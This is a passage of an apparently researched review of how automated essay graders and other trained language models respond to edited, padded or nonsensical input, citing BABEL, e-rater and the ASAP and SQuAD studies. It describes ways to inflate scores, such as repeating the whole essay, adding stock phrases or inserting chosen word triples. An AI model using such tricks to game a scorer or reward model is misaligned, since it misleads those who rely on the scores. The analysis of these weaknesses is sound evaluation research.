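Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for applicants to graduate schools, scores essays with a program called e-rater. E-rater measures features such as grammatical errors, the rarity of words, and the number and length of paragraphs. It combines these measurements in a weighted sum that approximates human grades.

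Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited experts in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that e-rater would grade higher or lower than they deserved. Human experts graded the same essays. According to Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, the invited experts found it easier to get a grade that was too high than one that was too low. Repeating paragraphs worked at the time, as did using sophisticated vocabulary and stock phrases that signal the structure of an argument. Since the experts were trying to exploit the program, the exercise couldn't show how often ordinary students receive undeserved grades.

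In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that generates nonsense essays. Perelman (2020) recalls in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they met once a week and finished in four weeks. One BABEL essay contains the sentence "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's paid practice website for the GRE. Every one scored at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 6, and 16 received a 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman reached that length by generating two essays from the same keywords and interleaving their paragraphs. Three other grading programs also gave BABEL essays high scores.

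Cahill and colleagues at ETS later repeated the test on a much larger scale, generating 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks in high-stakes exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, gave more 3s on three of the tasks, but its scores barely changed on the fourth and did not change on the fifth, which asks candidates to compare arguments from two sources. Perelman points out that almost all the essays for that task still received a 5. Cahill and colleagues agree that the scores remained much higher than the essays deserved.

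BABEL essays have no originals to compare them with, but one ETS experiment used edited versions of real essays. According to Cahill and colleagues, Bejar and others (2014) replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80–90% of the essays. If the synonyms fitted their sentences, the unchanged score was correct. Perelman objects that the change was small, only ten words in a 200-word essay.

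### Edited student essays

Kabra and colleagues applied their toolkit of additions, deletions and other modifications to 2,600 answers to the eight ASAP questions. They tested five research graders:

- **EASE** is an open-source program that, like e-rater, scores measured features of the text.
- **LSTM-MoT** is a neural network that processes the words in order and averages its results over the essay.
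- **SkipFlow** is a neural network with a component meant to capture coherence.
- **Memory-Nets** compares each essay with stored examples of every grade.
- **The BERT grader** combines BERT with measured features. Its developers designed it to cope with shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays.

The paper's general conclusion is that essay graders are "highly overstable". The results for the individual graders are more varied.

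SkipFlow best fits the description of overstability. When the researchers added text, its score increases averaged 8.7% of the scoring range and its decreases averaged 6.9%. On a 0–3 scale, that is about a quarter of a point in either direction.

EASE's scores also changed only a little, but mostly in the wrong direction. It raised an average of 82% of scores across the edits, and 83% when the edit introduced grammatical errors. After additions, the rises averaged 12% of the range, or 0.36 points on a 0–3 scale and about 7 points on the 0–60 scale. Kabra and colleagues call EASE overstable because its changes were small. But a rise above the tester's tolerance is a wrong-direction response, and the published averages don't show how many rises were that large.

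Memory-Nets behaved like the hypothetical grader B in the previous section, whose scores changed a lot but bore no relation to the damage. After text was added, it raised about half the scores by roughly 30% of the range. After text was deleted, it raised 54% of the scores by an average of 30% and lowered the rest by 22%.

LSTM-MoT is the exception to the paper's conclusion. It raised only 8.6% of the scores after additions. Kabra and colleagues infer that it lowered the other 91.4%, though that group also includes any essays whose scores stayed the same. The scores that fell dropped by an average of 27% of the score range. Deletions produced almost the same result, and after modifications such as shuffled sentences and bad grammar, LSTM-MoT lowered 89% of the scores. The BERT grader also lowered most scores after deletions, by even larger amounts.

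It is less clear that LSTM-MoT was responding to content. The average fall in its scores was 27% after additions, 26.4% after deletions and 23% after modifications, although these edits damage an essay in different ways. The toolkit has no neutral edits as controls, so the grader may have marked down any text unlike the essays it was trained on.

These averages were probably calculated within each group, although the researchers' printed formula divides by the number of all essays. LSTM-MoT's reported average rise after additions is 6.1% of the score range. If that were an average over all essays, the 8.6% of essays whose scores rose would have gained an average of about 71% of the range, which is hardly credible. The comparisons above therefore treat the figures as averages within each group.

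Two further results suggest that the graders responded weakly to how much of an essay was changed and strongly to its length. When the researchers changed 25% of an essay instead of 5%, the average fall in score was only 34% larger, and the average rise was 47% larger. The researchers also compared adding text that made an essay longer with adding text while keeping the essay at its original length. Letting the essay grow increased the number of essays with higher scores by 12% when the text was added at the start and by 7% when it was added at the end. It made no such difference when the text was added in the middle.

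Kabra and colleagues also conclude that the graders don't check relevance, because related and unrelated additions had similar effects on scores. Their survey of human raters weakens this argument, since the raters took an average of 38.2% off the original score for encyclopedia sentences related to the question and 32.8% for song lyrics. Random sentences from a relevant article evidently did not help an essay, so a good grader might also have treated the two kinds of padding alike.

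### What the 200 raters thought

Two hundred people took part in the survey. One group saw the original essay with its score and then scored the edited version, while the other group scored both. The text of the paper states that every rater marked every edited essay down, but its table of results shows less agreement:

| Edit | Raters who lowered the score | Raters who raised it | Average fall, as a share of the original score |
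|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics added | 91.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Grammatical errors | 91.3% | 6.2% | 39.5% |
| True but unrelated facts added | 88.6% | 8.6% | 29.2% |
| False statements added | 79.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% |
| Sentences repeated | 71.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Sentences shuffled | 68.6% | 14.5% | 24.2% |

Most human raters treated all these edits as important, but nearly a third did not lower the score of a shuffled essay. The researchers chose the survey cases partly by how the automated graders had scored them, so the gap between people and machines in these cases isn't an estimate of the gap on edited essays in general.

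The raters deducted slightly more for true facts than for false ones. The graders did the reverse, which Kabra and colleagues count in the graders' favour because a false statement ought to lower the score more. The raters saw only a selection of essays, so their figures aren't enough to show which pattern is right.

### The graders' scores for BABEL essays

Kabra and colleagues also gave the five graders BABEL essays, which they believe should all have scored zero. They write that almost all the graders awarded at least 60% of the scoring range, but their table supports this for only three of the five. The figures below give each score as a share of the range, so 10 on a scale from 2 to 12 counts as 80%.

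| Grader | Lowest score on any question | Highest score on any question | Questions with at least 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87% | 97% | 8 of 8 |
| Memory-Nets | 60% | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| EASE | 30% | 80% | 7 of 8 |
| LSTM-MoT | 30% | 57% | 0 of 8 |
| SkipFlow | 20% | 40% | 0 of 8 |

A score of 57% is far too high for gibberish, so LSTM-MoT also fails the test. SkipFlow gave nonsense the lowest scores, but its scores hardly changed when the researchers damaged real essays. The BERT grader usually lowered its score when text was removed from an essay, yet it gave BABEL essays nearly full marks. A grader's score for nonsense is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to edits, so the BABEL results for e-rater can't show how it would respond to edited essays, which nobody tested.

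### Shuffled and shortened essays

Singla and colleagues tested SkipFlow, Memory-Nets and a simpler BERT grader of their own, using 100 essays for each of the eight questions. Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for Memory-Nets and 3% for BERT. Almost half of the scores that changed went up. Shuffling the individual words, which leaves no readable sentences, gave similar results.

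In another test, they removed words from each essay, starting with those that contributed least to the grader's score according to an attribution method. With a quarter of the words removed, the BERT grader's QWK was still at least 95% of its original value. The other two graders tolerated even more deletion. The human grades were for the complete essays, so the high agreement means that the grader gave the shortened essays roughly the grades the complete ones had earned.

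The researchers deleted words that the grader was already ignoring, so the scores were bound to change less than they would after random deletions. Deleting 40% of the words changed Memory-Nets' scores by less than 1%, while an earlier test that deleted a similar number lowered the same grader's scores by 20%. The experiment shows that someone can ruin an essay without changing its score much, but not that a student who leaves out a quarter of the words will keep the same grade.

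In one example, the researchers kept only the 40% of words that mattered most to each grader and put them in random order. SkipFlow's score went from 25 to 26 out of 30, Memory-Nets' from 16 to 15 and BERT's from 4 to 5. The BERT result is weaker evidence because a score of 4 could not fall much further.

The graders also did not lower their scores for false statements. Adding a false statement to the start of one essay left Memory-Nets' score at 18 out of 30 and raised the other two graders' scores by a point each. Replacing the most influential 10% and the least influential 10% of an essay's words with similar words changed scores by 9.8% for SkipFlow, 2.4% for Memory-Nets and 3% for BERT.

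To find out whether the scores should have changed, Singla and colleagues showed two raters 50 edited essays from each test, alongside the originals. Both raters had more than five years' experience in language testing. They agreed that the score should fall in every case for every type of edit except replaced words, where they recommended a lower score in 78% of cases. They often commented that they couldn't understand the edited text. Their judgements are better evidence that the edits were material than the researchers' own would be. But the raters said only whether the score should change and in which direction, not by how much, so we can't calculate how much of the expected fall the graders missed. The raters also knew which text was the original, so the marking wasn't blind.

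Adding just a few words could sharply change the same graders' scores. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's scores on one question by an average of half the scoring range. On another question, adding "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered 97% of the scores, by an average of 30% of the range. The raters thought such additions deserved a small deduction. A general insensitivity to edits therefore does not explain why SkipFlow's scores stayed stable after shuffling.

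### Nonsense as a short answer

Short-answer graders have a different task from essay graders. If a biology question asks what pandas eat, "Pendas are eating bambboo" deserves full credit because the question tests knowledge, not spelling. In *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) tested whether graders that accept such errors would also give credit for nonsense. They used a short-answer counterpart to the ASAP essay data, with ten questions from science and English.

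The researchers tested two graders. One was a conventional classifier that looks for short sequences of characters and words that tend to occur in good answers, and the other was a neural network. The researchers used 25 methods to produce 1,000 bad answers each. Some answers consisted of random letters, some of phrases from real answers strung together at random, and some of correct answers with their words shuffled. Others came from GPT-2, an early text-generating model, which wrote fluent sentences without the required content. An answer counted as rejected if the grader gave it zero.

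The conventional grader rejected about 77% of the bad answers on average, and the neural network only 53%. Yet the neural network matched human grades on real answers more closely, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.77 compared with 0.67. Both graders were more likely to accept nonsense made from the question's vocabulary. They accepted up to 60% of the shuffled answers.

On one chemistry question, the conventional grader accepted more than 90% of the strings of random characters, and it gave "nswvtnvakgxpm" full marks. The string contains the pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg", which the grader had learned to associate with correct answers. The first two occur in words like "constant" and "investigation", and "kg" is a useful unit. Matching pieces of words lets the grader correctly treat "bambboo" as "bamboo", but it can also make the grader accept a string that contains no words.

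Most of these answers have no original, so like BABEL essays they reveal undeserved credit, not overstability. The shuffled answers do have originals, but the rejection rate misses partial drops in score. If shuffling lowers a correct answer's score from 3 points to 1, the grader has responded strongly, yet Ding and colleagues count the answer as accepted. They also assume that a shuffled answer deserves no credit. A teacher marking only for knowledge might give some credit to "bamboo pandas eat", and the researchers report no human scores that would test this assumption.

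### Newer graders

Later graders respond to some of the damage that older ones missed. For *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 15,528 school essays from the PERSUADE collection and tested it on another 10,356. Human raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6 for overall quality. The model's QWK was 0.87, higher than the ASAP graders' QWK, though they were tested on different essays.

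| Edit to a PERSUADE essay | Mean change in score | Standard deviation of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Words scrambled | −2.10 | 1.0 |
| Blocks of text scrambled | −0.06 | 0.2 |
| Three impressive but empty sentences added | −0.05 | 0.2 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added | −0.09 | 0.1 |
| Whole essay repeated once | +0.93 | 0.3 |
| Whole essay repeated twice | +1.28 | 0.6 |

The first row shows that DeBERTa takes word order into account, since scrambling the words lowered its scores by more than two points on average, and by 4.29 points for essays that people had given a 6. The graders tested by Singla and colleagues barely reacted to scrambled words.

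The grader seems much less responsive to the order of ideas. When the researchers scrambled the blocks of text between line breaks, the score fell by only 0.06 points on average. The standard deviation of 0.2 rules out large rises and falls that cancel each other. But the edit may have been mild, because a block can be a whole paragraph, and an essay typed without line breaks would not have changed at all. Nobody rescored the scrambled essays by hand, so the result suggests overstability but doesn't establish it.

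The clearest fault was a wrong-direction response to repetition. When the researchers pasted in a second copy of the essay, nearly 80% of essays gained at least a point, and about 10% gained two. A second copy adds no argument or evidence, and most people in the survey by Kabra and colleagues marked an essay down for repeating even some of its sentences. The same trick had worked on e-rater, a far less sophisticated model, around 2001, more than twenty years earlier.

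It didn't work on a scorer built with language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which Walsh and Ivan tested in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026). The scorer grades a situational judgement test, in which students read or watch a scenario and explain what they would do. The language models look for behaviours that the question is meant to elicit, such as involving others in a decision, and a conventional regression turns these findings into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test.

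The researchers edited 545 real answers, chosen to cover all 30 questions and the full range of scores. The original answers averaged 3.11. Adding a second copy of each answer lowered the average to 2.82. Replacing each answer with one written for a different question lowered it to 2.38 when the two questions tested the same skill, and to 1.69 when they tested different skills. This scorer evidently does respond to large changes in content.

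The scoring model may still be too generous to answers that miss the question. Answers about the right skill but the wrong scenario received the lowest possible score only 13.2% of the time. Many of the others should have scored lower if the rubric requires an answer to the question, though some credit is reasonable if any sign of the skill counts. Walsh and Ivan consider the penalty appropriate, but they didn't have anyone rescore the mismatched answers.

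### Is an unchanged score after padding good or bad?

Walsh and Ivan also padded the answers. Adding a sentence that named the skill being tested changed the average score from 3.11 to 3.09, and adding a restatement of the scenario changed it to 3.12, though the restatement made the answers 77% longer. They call the scorer "robust" to this padding. Kabra and colleagues would call an essay grader overstable if its score stayed the same after similar padding, but both descriptions can be right because the rubrics differ.

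The situational judgement test measures personal and professional skills, and its designers exclude spelling, grammar, structure and organisation from the score. A student who proposes a group meeting shows the same willingness to collaborate whether or not the answer also restates the scenario, so this padding should not change the score. The ASAP essays, however, also test writing, and irrelevant text makes an essay less focused and harder to follow. More than 90% of the raters marked essays down for added song lyrics, most often citing relevance, organisation and grammar.

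| Padding | What the score is meant to measure | Did people rescore the text? | Meaning of an unchanged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics in an ASAP essay | Writing, and on some questions understanding of a passage | Yes, and 91.8% lowered it | Overstability, at least where writing counts |
| Three empty sentences in a PERSUADE essay | Overall writing quality | No | Uncertain, since raters might not take off a whole point |
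| A restated scenario in a judgement-test answer | Personal and professional skills, without regard to organisation | No | Correct under the stated criteria |

Four of the eight ASAP questions test reading comprehension, and a teacher who marked only a student's understanding of the passage might disregard the lyrics. The survey results aren't broken down by question, so they can't show whether raters treated the comprehension questions differently.

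Ravindran and Choi call their grader robust to the three empty sentences because they were looking for undeserved increases. That standard is sensible for detecting cheating, but as in CheckList's tweet test, a model passes whenever its score doesn't change.

Because the judgement-test rubric doesn't count organisation, repeating an answer shouldn't change its score, since the second copy neither adds nor removes content. The fall from 3.11 to 2.82 for repeated answers therefore looks like mild oversensitivity by Walsh and Ivan's own criteria, although they welcome it as a sign that the scorer rewards precision over length. The fall is still less harmful than the rise in DeBERTa's scores, since it gives students no reason to repeat themselves.

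The fourth kind of padding was a stock sentence in which the student promises to be respectful and non-judgmental. It raised the average to 3.28. Some of this increase may be deserved because the sentence describes relevant behaviour, but students can memorise it and add it to any answer.

The scorer also mostly ignored changes that its rubric requires it to ignore. Random errors in up to 30% of the characters lowered the average score only to 2.98, though errors in 40% lowered it to 2.24. Rewriting answers at a reading level about six school grades lower changed the average by about a tenth of a point. On an exam that tests writing, the same results would count as serious overstability.

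The estimates of the average score change from padding are precise. For the sentence naming the skill, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to +0.07 standard deviations, so an important average change is unlikely. But Walsh and Ivan don't report how individual scores changed or what the scorer's noise floor was.

None of the essay and short-answer experiments described here reverses a single claim and leaves the rest of the text alone, as the dam example does. Most of their edits are crude, such as deleting sentences, scrambling words or pasting in lyrics. If a grader's score doesn't change when an essay is scrambled, it probably won't change when "helped" becomes "ruined" either. Even if scrambling does change the score, as it does with DeBERTa, reversing a claim might not, because the sentence remains fluent and on topic.

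### Graders in actual use

E-rater is the only grader here with public evidence from an established high-stakes exam, and most of that evidence concerns versions from 2016 or earlier. Perelman's website says e-rater gives one of the two grades that each GRE essay receives. Cahill and colleagues explain that when e-rater's score is far from the human rater's, ETS sends the essay to more human raters and typically discards the machine's score. Perelman's original results came from the practice website, where no person checked the grade, so a BABEL essay would probably not have kept its 5 on the real exam.

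ETS also flags suspicious essays. In a later summary of their study, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that the study led ETS to add some of these flags to e-rater. According to Perelman, the flags cover excessive repetition, off-topic text and unusual length. They caught none of the 106,239 BABEL essays, so ETS built a filter to detect such essays.

Some evidence suggests that real candidates have benefited from e-rater's weaknesses. Perelman cites a 2012 ETS study in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China, on average, more than half a point higher than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which a person would recognise as slightly off topic but e-rater would reward for their grammar and structure. Perelman thinks e-rater's failure to detect many errors with "a" and "the" may also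 contribute. Either way, e-rater missed something human raters took into account, but the difference in scores can't show which explanation is right.

Not all automated scoring has the safeguard of a second grade from a human. Singla and colleagues cite press reports that Ohio's schools use automated scoring without human involvement, and that students in Utah got higher scores by including unrelated content. These reports are a reason for concern, but they aren't controlled tests. Outside researchers can't always run such tests. Perelman says that in 2012 the publisher Pearson refused to let him try its grading program because he wanted to show why it didn't work.

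Kabra and colleagues, Singla and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues tested research models or open-source programs trained on public collections of student work. These graders show what ordinary training methods can produce, but a commercial grader may use different features, more data and additional checks. Ravindran and Choi work at ETS, but they built their DeBERTa model for a preliminary study, and its weakness on repeated essays doesn't mean that today's e-rater has the same weakness. The judgement-test scorer is closer to practice because its developers run the test, but they intend the test mainly to give students low-stakes feedback.

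## Do other trained language models ignore changes in their input?

Models that answer questions, compare sentences or draw inferences can also keep their answers after edits that should change them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published between 2017 and 2021, on models far smaller than today's. Some of these experiments used smaller edits than the essay studies, such as changing one name in a question, and several also tested people on the same edited text.

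### Questions about a passage

Jia and Liang ran their test on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A model answers by copying words from the paragraph. Its F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely those words match the correct answer.

A program wrote the distracting sentences by changing key words in the question, choosing a fake answer and combining the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Someone looking for the ABC division can ignore that sentence because it is about NBC.

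The average F1 score of 16 models on 1,000 questions fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This is a worst case, because for each question Jia and Liang used whichever of up to five added sentences lowered the model's score most. When they picked one sentence at random, the models averaged about 47, while people's average score fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

The errors suggest that the models were matching words. The four models that the researchers studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their errors. They did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves little overlap between the question and the added sentence.

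Training on distractors raised one model's F1 score on the test from 34.8 to 70.4, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers. The retrained model then scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

This experiment is only indirect evidence of overstability, because the correct answer never changes. Welbl and colleagues tested for overstability directly by changing the question. In one passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked about the fort's new name, a BERT model correctly answered "San Mateo" and gave that answer a probability of 98%. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model still answered "San Mateo", with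 a probability of 99%.

For each question, a program tried up to 7,680 versions with different names. It counted a success if the model gave its old answer with a higher probability than before. The search succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer and 34.5% of those RoBERTa had tried. Welbl and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that 84% of the altered questions needed a different answer or had none. Swapping other kinds of words succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but only 51% of those successes were valid in this sense.

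These rates show how often a determined search can find a change that the model ignores. The model ignores ordinary changes much less often. When the researchers looked for substitutes in a large collection of existing questions, they rarely found one that worked. But the rates also exclude cases where the model kept its answer with a slightly lower probability, which are overstable too.

### Deleting words until almost nothing is left

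Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, shortened inputs while keeping the model's answer fixed. They defined the importance of a word $x_i$ as the probability that the model loses when the word disappears:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the model's original answer $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without that word. A program estimated this quantity for every word, removed one of the least important words and repeated the process for as long as the answer stayed the same.

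On SQuAD, the questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words. One model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After the program cut the question to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Questions about pictures also shrank to 2.3 words on average.

Shortening the questions left the models' accuracy unchanged by design, but crowd workers could no longer answer most of them. The workers' F1 score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%.

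An intermediate step in another example is more informative, because it is hard to know what a model should do with the question "did". A passage states where the Panthers and the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. The program removed "Broncos" first because it ranked that word as the least important. The question no longer identified a team, but the model gave the same answer with almost the same confidence.

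Like Singla and colleagues' deletions from essays, this search targets words the model already ignores, but the example shows that these can include the key word in a question.

### Shuffling the words

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested models based on BERT and two of its relatives on six tasks with two possible labels. They used only examples that a model had classified correctly, half with each label, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. On five tasks, the models still gave the correct label for between 76% and 89% of the examples. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, they did so for 51%, about what guessing would give.

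Some of the unchanged answers were right. Half of the pairs in the duplicate-question task aren't duplicates, and shuffling the words of one question doesn't change that. But the models kept 83% of their answers on this task, so even if they kept every answer of "not duplicate", they must still have answered "duplicate" for at least 66% of the shuffled duplicates. In the sentiment task, an unchanged answer is even more likely to be right. For example, a person would probably also call a scrambled version of "the film's performances are thrilling" positive.

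Swapping two nouns is a more revealing edit, because the sentence can stay fluent while its meaning changes. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the duplicate-question task, 87% of the models' answers stayed the same after such swaps, so by the same arithmetic the models still classified at least 74% of the duplicate pairs as duplicates. A few swaps may leave the meaning intact, as in "cats and dogs", but such cases can hardly account for so many unchanged answers.

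Two other studies examined textual inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, sorted the words of each hypothesis alphabetically. On MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, a RoBERTa model gave the same answer 79% of the time, with an average confidence of about 95%. The researchers also asked crowd workers to label 450 inputs damaged in nine ways. The workers chose the correct label for 35% of these inputs, compared with 77% of undamaged ones.

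Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words in both sentences of each MNLI pair in 100 different ways. On pairs that a larger RoBERTa model had originally labelled correctly, it stayed right for an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions, about twice the rate of guessing. A Chinese dataset gave a similar result, 72.6%. The model also labelled at least one shuffled version correctly for 98.7% of all MNLI pairs, but this is weak evidence because random guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

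Two experts in textual inference labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly after shuffling, so the comparison exaggerates the model's lead, but one expert still did little better than chance.

The words alone often contain enough clues. In one pair, some people "weren't operating at the level of metaphor" in the premise but "were" in the hypothesis. The sentences otherwise share almost all their words, so a model can guess "contradiction" without knowing the order. Gupta and colleagues trained models only on shuffled text to test how much such clues help. These models reached about 97% of the usual accuracy on intact MNLI sentences. Models can therefore perform well on the intact sentences without using word order much.

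### Leaving out half of the input

Some models can do textual inference without seeing the premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone and compared it with a program that always chose the most common label. The table gives their results for five of the ten datasets they tested.

| Collection | Hypothesis only | Commonest label | Best published result at the time |
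|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| MNLI | 55.5% | 35.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| MPE | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |

The hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six collections and matched it on the other four. It did especially well on SNLI and MNLI, where crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The classifier could predict many of these labels from the workers' wording alone. On SPR, which a program built from templates, it did better than the best published model that used both the premise and the hypothesis.

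This experiment reveals a weakness in the data. The hypothesis-only classifier never receives a premise, so its success doesn't prove that an ordinary model ignores the premise. On SNLI, the best ordinary model was right about 20 percentage points more often, which suggests that it used the premise at least some of the time. To find out how much a particular model relies on the premise, a tester would have to remove or replace the premise in that model's input. The same partial-input test works for a reward model if the tester removes or replaces the user's question.

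### Rating how close two texts are

Learned metrics are also scoring models, which grade machine translations and other generated text, often by estimating how close it is to a reference text. *DEMETR* (2022) is a diagnostic study of translation metrics, and *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) examines metrics for generated text more broadly.

Pham and colleagues tested models that make a similar judgement, rating how close two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. On the unedited sentences, the rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's was 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Shuffling the words of one sentence in each pair lowered it only to 87.8, and swapping two nouns lowered it to 88.9.

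Pham and colleagues also found that the spread of ratings across the scale hardly changed, so the rank correlation didn't stay high just because every rating fell by the same amount. Nobody asked people to rate the shuffled pairs. The researchers suggest that ratings near zero would have been reasonable, though a lenient rater might give credit for a shared topic. There is less reason for such leniency when swapping nouns changes who did what to whom. The results suggest overstability, but without human ratings they can't show how large it is.

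### When a model has no way to decline

A textual-inference model has to choose among three labels, and arguably none of them fits a hypothesis whose words have been sorted alphabetically. If the model keeps its old answer, it may be insensitive to the change, or it may have had no better option. Whether this counts as overstability depends on the correct answer for such inputs, which researchers disagree about. Pham and colleagues treat "not duplicate" as a way of rejecting a shuffled question, while Gupta and colleagues hold that no label is correct and argue that a reliable model should at least become unsure.

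Gupta and colleagues also added the label "invalid" and trained their models to apply it to damaged examples. These models recognised between 95% and 99.8% of the damaged inputs, depending on the task, and their accuracy on normal inputs fell by less than two percentage points. This kind of model can therefore learn to detect such damage, even though the original models' answers didn't change.

The models had to be trained on the damaged examples. When Gupta and colleagues instead used an ordinary model and rejected any input on which its confidence was low, they caught only 29% to 58% of the damaged inputs. After Sinha and colleagues trained a model to be unsure about shuffled sentences, the share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. One would expect a share of about a third if the model now gave nearly every shuffled pair the same label.

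Having a suitable label for altered text doesn't always stop a model from ignoring the change. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports on a BERT model that labels sentences as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. The model accepted 185 of 967 sentences whose three-word chunks were out of order. With two-word chunks, it accepted 114. A few of these sentences may have remained grammatical by chance.

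Welbl and colleagues tested altered questions on models trained on two versions of SQuAD. The first version contains no unanswerable questions, so a model trained on it never learns to reply that a question has no answer. The second version contains many. A small search that changed one name per question fooled the first model on 70% of questions and the second on 34%. The first model's inability to reply that a question has no answer may explain much of the 70%, but it can't explain the 34%, because the second model could give that reply.

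Training BERT further on altered questions, with "no answer" as the correct reply, lowered its failure rate under the larger search from 54.7% to 18.9%. The model also became more likely to reply "no answer" in general, and its F1 score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2.

A label for invalid text also wouldn't help a grader notice a fluent false claim, such as "The dam ruined the farmers".

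### What carries over to newer models

The hypothesis-only result is a property of the collections, so better models don't change it. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only classifier as a baseline, now built on ELECTRA, a relative of BERT.

The other figures describe particular models and can change quickly, so they can't replace a test of a current large language model. The failure rate on altered names was 20 percentage points lower for RoBERTa than for BERT. On damaged text in 2021, the large versions of both models did no better than the small ones, and kept slightly more of their original answers. But the DeBERTa essay grader of 2025 responded strongly to scrambled words.

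Some newer work on scrambled text also studies edits that aren't material. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) uses BERT to investigate why language models can read words whose letters are out of order. Scrambling can make "form" and "from" look identical, but the rest of the sentence usually shows which one the writer meant.

Current chatbots can also reply that a question makes no sense, which the classifiers of 2021 could not do. A developer removes that option by instructing a language-model judge to return only a 1 or a 0.

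## Why do trained models stop responding to content?

The graded essays used in training seldom include long, fluent ones with false claims. A scorer can therefore learn to match the grades by relying on length and other features that usually come with good content, without responding much to the content itself. It can also agree well with human graders on ordinary test essays this way.

Researchers have tested this explanation on essay graders and speech graders. Two other explanations come from research on images. One is that the usual training loss, the quantity that training minimises, does not push a model to use more information once it can predict the labels. The other is that training a model to ignore small changes can also make it ignore small changes that matter. There is some evidence for the second effect in text classifiers too, but applying either explanation to essay graders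 is still an analogy.

### How a correlated cue displaces content

Suppose human raters grade essays on content alone. The human score is then $c$, the quality of an essay's content, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Essay length $\ell$, scaled the same way, has a correlation of 0.9 with $c$. The model measures content imperfectly, as $m = c + e$, where $e$ is independent noise with variance 1.

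A linear scorer gives each essay the score $w_m m + w_\ell \ell$. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average squared difference from the human score, and the best ones satisfy two equations:

$$2w_m + 0.9\,w_\ell = 1, \qquad 0.9\,w_m + w_\ell = 0.9.$$

The 2 is the variance of $m$, and the numbers on the right are the covariances of $m$ and $\ell$ with the human score. The solution is a weight of 0.16 on measured content and 0.76 on length. The resulting scores correlate with the human scores at 0.92, which would please most developers.

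Suppose someone rewrites an essay so that the quality of its content falls by 2 standard deviations while its length stays the same. The human score falls by 2, but the scorer's score falls by only 0.32 on average. Adding one standard deviation of length without improving the content raises the scorer's score by 0.76.

More training essays of the same kind wouldn't help, because these weights are already the best possible for them. Length alone has a correlation of 0.90 with the human score, so reading the content as well raises agreement only to 0.92. For any correlation $\rho$ between length and content, and any noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best weights are

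$$w_m = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}.$$

| Correlation of length with content | Noise variance | Weight on content | Weight on length | Correlation with human scores | Fall in score when content falls by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
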